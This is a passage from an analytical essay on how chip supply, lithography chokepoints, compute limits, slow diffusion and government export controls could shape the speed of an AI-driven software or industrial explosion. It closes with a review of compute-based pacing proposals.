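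Investment in the chip-technology loop has historically had large returns. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011 while the computing power of a chip grew a millionfold, or almost five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment. But much of the gain came from printing finer patterns, which needed new lithography machines. If lithography stopped improving, engineers could still design better chips for existing fabs, which can start printing a new design within weeks. They probably couldn't match the historical rate of improvement for long, though.

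### Software progress on installed chips

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a software-only explosion with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. AI has to become able to do more of the research tasks while also using less computing for each one. If it only learned new tasks, the same chips would have to cover more and more work. The tasks that people still do would slow down the rest if AI only became more efficient.

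Tadepalli estimates how many times capability and efficiency each double when total research effort doubles. An explosion requires both numbers to be above one. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide ranges that extend below one, and an explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulations. Efficiency matters most, since an explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress but occurs in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

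Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run AI researchers. It deliberately leaves out the computing needed to train new models and test ideas, so 49 per cent is probably too high if computing for either is scarce. Researchers who think of a better training method usually have to test it, and a test can occupy thousands of processors.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their computing per employee between 2014 and 2024 as chips became cheaper relative to wages. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so plenty of AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips. But experiments near the frontier need more computing as models get bigger. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of such experiments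 a company could run, instead of its raw computing, the elasticity was about zero.

The difference between these results decides whether a software-only explosion is plausible. Suppose computing makes up two-thirds of the cost of research. With an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make research only 1.5 times as productive. With an elasticity of 0.9, it would make research about 38 times as productive, and with an elasticity above one, there would be no limit.

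The data cannot show which figure is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations of four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. If that ratio changed much over the decade, both results could be wrong.

More recent evidence suggests that limited computing holds research back, but doesn't establish by how much. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering 1.6-fold but AI progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold, partly because experiments need computing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to make AI research 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the recent gain at about 9 per cent per point, based on a reported fourfold productivity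 gain at Anthropic that they consider an overestimate, but they expect the gain per point to rise.

Even excellent algorithms might need more chips before they became useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case,

C = min(A, T) · T,

where C is a model's capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until T grows. Real algorithms are less extreme, but some improvements do work much better in large training runs.

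If the leading AI companies did not have enough chips installed, they could first take over more of the world's existing supply. Epoch AI estimates that they probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so they could at least double their share without any new chips. After that, growth in their computing power would depend on chip production. An accident at a sole supplier would then slow the software explosion too, but only after months of reduced deliveries.

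### A review of explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, ask whether AI that can replace human workers would make world output grow by at least 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the normal rate. They examine nine objections and conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if such AI arrives.

One objection is that some input other than labour would hold growth back. They begin with history. Growth has sped up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 30-fold) since the early agricultural era, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, the slow growth of the human population. A statistical rule for estimating rare events then gives the chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up a further tenfold:

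1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%.

A single past bottleneck is very weak evidence, so Erdil and Besiroglu also look at particular inputs. The sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and cities could in principle cover far more land, so neither energy nor land would stop growth soon. Physical capital would not stop it either if the stock could grow by 30 per cent a year. China has grown by about 10 per cent a year for long periods and 15 per cent at its peak, without AI. They conclude that a physical bottleneck is "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, by which they mean a probability of 10 to 33 per cent.

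They treat capital as one input, so a scarce machine cannot hold up the rest. Chips enter a separate calculation, through their price. In a simple growth model with no technological progress, output grows by more than 30 per cent a year if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where c is the cost of the hardware and electricity for one AI worker and s is the share of output that the economy invests. At 2023 chip prices they put c at about $15,000, so the economy would have to invest a fifth of its output, which many countries already do. If a chip shortage doubled the cost, the required share would be about a third. If it raised the cost tenfold, the economy would have to invest everything it made. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they ignore the effect of demand on chip prices. They also expect better chips and software to cut the cost of an AI worker, which would work in the other direction.

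Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth, 30 per cent a year, is much lower than the yearly doubling in Binder's main estimate. It happens to equal the rate at which ASML plans to raise its output in 2027. After ten years, an economy growing at 30 per cent a year would be 14 times larger, while one doubling every year would be about a thousand times larger. Erdil and Besiroglu could therefore be right that bottlenecks won't prevent explosive growth, even if sole suppliers prevent most of the growth that Binder considers possible.

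If the same ability can overcome several obstacles, the chance that at least one of them stops growth is lower than it would be if the obstacles were independent. AI clever enough to get around a shortage of energy would probably also be good at getting around a shortage of lithography machines.

### Slow diffusion

Some forecasters expect AI to spread through the economy too slowly for chip supplies to matter much. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a version of this view in which some tasks take far more computing and data to automate than others. If output grew ten-thousandfold over 80 years, growth would average about 12 per cent a year. They find this objection to a fast takeoff more compelling than most, but think even a slow takeoff would last only 30 to 40 years.

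Survey evidence gives the slow view some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by only 0.8 per cent over the next three years. These answers describe AI that assists people, so they are weak evidence about AI and robots that replace people.

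Opposition to data centres can also slow the spread of AI. In the first three months of 2026, developers in the United States cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects because of local resistance. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. A government or town can cause this kind of delay even if every supplier delivers on time.

80,000 Hours adds that demand for chips could level off if robots lag behind. AI that can only think and write eventually runs out of valuable things to do, and an additional chip then earns less than it costs. Models in which people still do a few essential tasks give a similar result.

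If demand for chips grows slowly, a supplier that expands by 30 per cent a year can keep up, and chokepoints matter mainly when there is an accident. But suppliers act on these forecasts. If ASML and Zeiss expect AI to spread slowly and it spreads quickly, they will repeat on a larger scale the mistake ASML made with DUV machines in 2026.

### Software first, or chips and robots first

Davidson and colleagues consider three scenarios plausible. In a gradual takeoff, software and chip technology are not enough by themselves, and growth starts at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 because new factories take a long time to build. In a bumpy takeoff, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the world has to wait for chips and factories. In a rapid takeoff, software improves at least a millionfold, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips before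 software progress runs out.

In the earlier example, the need for chips outgrows the supply by a factor of 1.54 a year. If a thousandfold gain in effective compute let each chip do a thousand times as much work, the shortage would take 16 years to return to its original level. This estimate is generous, because part of the gain comes from training AI with less compute, and an economy full of robots mostly needs AI that takes little compute to run.

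A software explosion would also make forecasts based on today's engineering less reliable. The Samsung engineer's estimate, for example, assumes fabs much like today's. Far more capable AI might redesign the process to use fewer steps or less precise mirrors.

AI that is very good at improving algorithms may not be equally good at making mirrors. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI research, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, because a computer can quickly check whether an algorithm runs faster. A new mirror coating has to be made before anyone can check it. Davidson and colleagues also note that experts in chip technology often pass on their knowledge through apprenticeship, so AI companies have little of it to train on. If capabilities stay narrow, chipmakers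 might get abundant labour without much faster learning. In the timeline above, building a second source took 11.5 years without help and 5.3 years with faster learning.

If robots and chips have to come first, supply limits take effect sooner and AI is less able to remove them. 80,000 Hours suggests the world's car factories, converted to robot production, might make between 100 million and a billion robots a year. By the earlier calculation, a year's output of AI chips could control only 50 million robots if each needed ten times as much computing as Binder assumes. Chips would then run short before robot bodies, even at the low end of that range, and production records from the present boom would be the best guide to what happened next.

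### Time and control for governments

Chipmaking is easy to watch because so few places do it. A government would need to follow only about 65 deliveries of standard EUV machines in 2026 to know how fast the world could expand its most advanced fabs. The machines are also too large to hide easily. Countries that supply machines, parts or materials could slow an industrial explosion by refusing to ship them.

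Davidson and colleagues think the type of takeoff determines who has this power. A software explosion would favour whoever already owned the most chips and the best algorithms, probably in the United States. If progress also needed better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also have influence. If it needed many more factories, power would spread further, to countries such as China and Saudi Arabia that can build quickly. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether authoritarian states could achieve industrial dominance even if they lost the race to build advanced AI. Control over lithography machines would be one of the few ways to stop that, until those states had their own.

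People have evaded controls of this kind before. Britain banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Erdil and Besiroglu recount that people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s onwards, until Britain repealed the bans as futile in the 1840s. An EUV machine is much harder to smuggle than a blueprint, but China has similarly hired former ASML engineers and bought second-hand parts.

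Controls also give the excluded country a reason to build its own supply chain, as China is doing. So far they have delayed China considerably. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese AI chips, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. One data centre is a poor measure of a whole country, but the estimate is consistent with the slow progress of China's EUV project. If capable AI cut the time needed to copy ASML by two-thirds, as in the timeline above, the same controls would delay China much less.

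Restrictions on chipmaking machines work too slowly to affect a takeoff of a few months. A new machine takes about three months to install, a wafer spends about three more in the fab, and the finished processor goes on sale some ten weeks after that. A ban would therefore not affect the supply of processors for at least eight months. Its effect would then grow slowly, because existing machines would keep working. If the number of EUV machines would otherwise grow by a quarter each year, a one-year ban would leave 20 per cent fewer machines than planned, and a ten-year ban almost 90 per cent fewer. A ban on machines would therefore greatly slow a long industrial explosion but have almost no effect on a short software explosion. Withholding finished chips would work sooner, but a country would keep the chips it already had.

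Limits on the use of installed chips could take effect immediately if governments could detect violations. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that training runs above about 10²⁷ operations would be large enough for governments to police for some time. But Anthropic used less than a tenth of that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, about 8,000 H100 processors could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. Even if it took four times as many, they would have less than 2 per cent of the computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate.

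In *backslashN's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 December 2026, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on checking how much computing companies use. Another user replied that the figures cover most but not all of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have needed more computing. If so, that would help governments find the leading company, but not the followers that later reach the same level with less.

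Several proposals from late 2026 do not rely on chip suppliers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses one from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. AI companies would adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text, and would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but thinks this one has drawbacks, partly because it ignores what models learn in later training.

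In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies record every job their processors run and publish how much computing goes to each purpose. In their example, the share of computing spent on making AI more capable falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. They concede that companies could cheat the basic version, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Such a system could slow a software explosion within days of an agreement, while chip production continued as before.
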